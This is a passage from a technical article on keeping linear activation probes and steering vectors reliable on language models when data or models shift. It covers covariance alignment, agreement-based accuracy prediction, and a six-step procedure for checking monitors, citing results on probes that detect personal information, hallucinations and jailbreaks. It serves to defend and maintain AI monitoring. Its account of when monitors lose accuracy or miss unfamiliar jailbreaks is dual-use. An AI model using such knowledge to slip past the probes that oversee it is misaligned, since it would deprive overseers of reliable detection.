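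The effective number of source texts falls far more when source and target are easy to tell apart. If both are Gaussian with the same covariance and their averages are *D* standard deviations apart, the effective number shrinks by a factor of exp(*D*²). At *D* = 3, about 8,100 source texts have an effective number of one.

Language models often separate datasets at least this clearly. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) compared two samples of tweets, one selected for containing emoticons and the other for mentioning certain subjects. Plotting two principal components of the activations visibly separated the samples in five of six models. Yet GPT-2, fine-tuned on the first sample, classified the sentiment of the second with 84% accuracy. A shift this visible can make weighting impractical without doing much harm to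 the classifier.

### Aligning the covariances

Other methods transform the activations from one distribution to match the covariance of the other. Let *C*ₛ and *C*ₜ be the total covariances of source and target, with the classes pooled. Correlation alignment, which Baochen Sun, Jiashi Feng and Kate Saenko published in 2016, multiplies the source activations by *C*ₜ^½ *C*ₛ^−½ and fits a new classifier to the result. This can harm a mean-difference probe. In example A with balanced classes, where the noise correlation reversed, refitting the mean difference this way lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.84.

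The reverse mapping keeps the original probe and transforms the target activations. It subtracts the target average, multiplies by *C*ₛ^½ *C*ₜ^−½ and adds the source average. Applying the mean-difference probe to the result gives the same scores, apart from a constant, as using the direction *C*ₜ^−½ *C*ₛ^½ δₛ on the original target activations. In the same example, this mapping raises the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99.

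That success depends on the activations having been stretched but not turned. The map *C*ₛ^½ *Q* *C*ₜ^−½ matches the covariances equally well for any rotation or reflection *Q*, so leaving *Q* out is an assumption, and some choices of *Q* reverse the probe's ranking. Matching the averages is also risky if positives are much rarer in the target, because it misplaces the threshold just as centring the data does.

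Running the same texts through two models can identify the rotation between their activation spaces. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted logistic probes on two models and applied them unchanged after updates such as compression and fine-tuning. Duan then ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new versions and used the paired activations to fit a map from the new space back to the old one. Of 216 combinations of monitor, layer and update, 111 needed repair. The map repaired all of them by the fairly lenient standard of recovering half the lost AUROC or exceeding 0.70. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to about 0.86, their original level. Shuffling the pairs made the probes much worse.

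Here only the model changed. When the texts change, natural pairs rarely exist, though rewriting source texts in the target's style could create some. *TruthPrInt* (2025) works without pairs by projecting activations from both domains onto similar low-dimensional subspaces before applying a hallucination detector for vision-language models. It reports good detection even when the data and the model changed together. Whether the same projection would help a mean-difference probe is not yet known.

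### Agreement between classifiers

Accuracy on a source and a target dataset often follows a straight line across many different classifiers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that when it does, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree follows a line with much the same slope and intercept. Agreement needs no labels, so the prediction works as follows:

1. For each pair of classifiers, measure how often they give the same answer on source texts and on target texts.
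2. Fit a line to these pairs of agreement rates.
3. Apply the line to each classifier's source accuracy to predict its target accuracy.

The method fails where the accuracies do not follow a line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) mentions two such datasets, one of tissue images and one of search questions. Spurious correlations are more worrying for probes. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement systematically overestimates accuracy when they are present.

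If two probes' scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ and each probe's threshold is its mean score, the probes agree on a share 1 − arccos(ρ)/180° of texts. A correlation of 0.95 gives 90% agreement. Mean-difference probes fitted on random subsets of one source all contain the same spurious attribute, so they still agree after its link to the label has reversed. Disagreement among them suggests sampling noise, but agreement is very weak evidence that they will work on the target data. Probes fitted on separately collected datasets make a better comparison, although they can still share an error. Baek and colleagues also describe the matching lines as specific to neural networks, so they may not hold for a set of linear probes on one frozen model.

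An operator with records of earlier shifts can also use them to learn which probes tend to fail. Duan trained predictors on the outcomes of past updates, using the monitor, the layer, the original AUROC and geometric features such as the distance between class averages. For kinds of update absent from the training data, predicted and actual changes in AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for simple averages of past results. Adding the geometric features raised the correlation in ordinary cross-validation only from 0.68 to 0.70. For a model absent from the training data, the predictors' gain over simple averages was only 0.03.

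### Predictors of reliable steering

Researchers who steer with mean differences have also looked for ways to predict failure, and their measures might be useful for probes. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed mean differences for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. On about a third of test prompts, steering moved the model away from the intended answer. Steering tended to work better when two measures of the training activations were higher: the average cosine between the individual pair differences and their mean, and the discriminability index *d*′, which is the signal-to-noise ratio of the mean-difference probe on its own training data.

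*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, |δ|² divided by tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₀), which correlated with steerability at 0.76. This ratio counts variance in every dimension, not only along the probe. Multiplying it by the number of examples per class gives the squared length of the mean difference divided by its expected squared sampling error, so the ratio measures how precisely the direction has been estimated. Consistent with this, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with recovery of the true direction in the paper's simulations.

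*d*′ is also useful for choosing which layers to steer. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried only the three layers with the highest *d*′ and recovered a median of 97% of the best possible improvement on multiple-choice questions, and 90% to 100% on open-ended text. They could not reliably predict whether steering would work on an individual open-ended example.

These studies trained and tested on the same kind of prompt, so they provide little evidence about distribution shift. A more basic problem with treating steering reliability as classification accuracy is that steering depends on how the model's later layers respond when somebody adds the direction to the activations, while classification depends on where the target texts fall along that direction. A probe can classify texts using information that those layers never use.

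In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), a logistic probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer of a Gemma model, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a linear probe on Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 1.000, but steering with it left average tool use at 1.235, while steering with the mean difference left it at 0.235. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. This improved steering substantially and lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

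Lee and colleagues found that ranking layers by Cohen's *d*, which has the same form as *d*′, was a poor way to choose layers for logistic probes that detect hallucinations. A high *d*′ on source data is evidence of a good source AUROC, but it gives no information about the target.

### A checking procedure

The six checks below start with those that need no target labels. Some of the six are based on published tests, mostly of logistic probes, and others only on the derivations.

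1. Compare source mean differences across subsets. Split the source data into random halves to measure sampling noise. If the two halves' mean differences have a cosine of 0.5, the full mean difference has a cosine of about 0.82 with the true one. Then split by dataset, topic or format. Much lower cosines between these groups than between random subsets of the same size suggest that the direction depends on where the texts came from. Holding out each group in turn tests this directly.

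Published support is fairly good. For most of Braun's behaviours, the mean difference from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the one from 500 pairs, though drawing the smaller sets from the larger ones inflates this figure. In David and Fomin's work on Gemma, mean differences from different attack sources were nearly orthogonal and transferred poorly.

2. Measure the target variance along the probe. When positives are rare, nearly all unlabelled traffic is negative, so its score variance should be compared with that of the source negatives and not of the whole source set. A large increase is a warning that the AUROC has probably fallen. This step follows only from the transfer formula. A normal variance doesn't rule out a mean difference that has turned away.

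3. Check the score offset. Compare the average target score with the average for source negatives, or with the overall source average if the class shares are similar. A large difference means that the old threshold is probably wrong. It can come from a displacement of all texts or from a change in the share of positives, and the average alone cannot distinguish them. Tehabsim and colleagues demonstrated the danger with logistic probes, which raised far more false alarms than intended on real users' prompts.

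4. Label a small target sample. This is the first step that can reveal a reversed ranking. A formula published by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil in 1982 gives the variance of an AUROC of *A* measured on *n* examples per class as

   [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂ − 2*A*²)] / *n*²

   where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). With *A* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, *Q*₁ is 0.667 and *Q*₂ is 0.711, so the variance is 2.02/400 and the standard error is 0.07. The 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.94. Forty labels are therefore enough to distinguish a useful probe from one at chance, but not an AUROC of 0.8 from one of 0.9. With 100 examples per class, the standard error is 0.03.

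Most of the labelling effort goes into finding positives. If one text in 1,000 is positive, finding 20 by random sampling takes about 20,000 labels. Sampling high-scoring texts more heavily works with fewer labels, provided each text is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. Writing positives by hand takes even less work, but they may differ from real ones.

5. Compare the mean difference with shrunken Fisher directions on the same labelled sample. A few candidates fixed in advance are better than a long search, because the best of many directions on 40 texts will look good partly by luck. Reasonable choices are the plain mean difference, the source direction with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and the source mean difference corrected with a regularised target covariance. Testing them on the same texts makes the comparison more precise. If two AUROCs each have a standard error of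 0.07 and their errors correlate at 0.8, the standard error of their difference is about 0.045.

Published tests support shrinkage on matched data. The support for using shrinkage after a shift, and for using the target covariance, comes from the derivation.

6. Reset the threshold. When positives are rare, the score exceeded by 1% of unlabelled traffic gives a false positive rate of at most slightly over 1%, with no labels at all. Recall at that threshold still has to come from labelled positives, and with 20 of them a recall of 90% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this kind of reset on ordinary prompts with logistic probes. It brought false alarms back to the chosen rate but lowered recall on unfamiliar jailbreaks.
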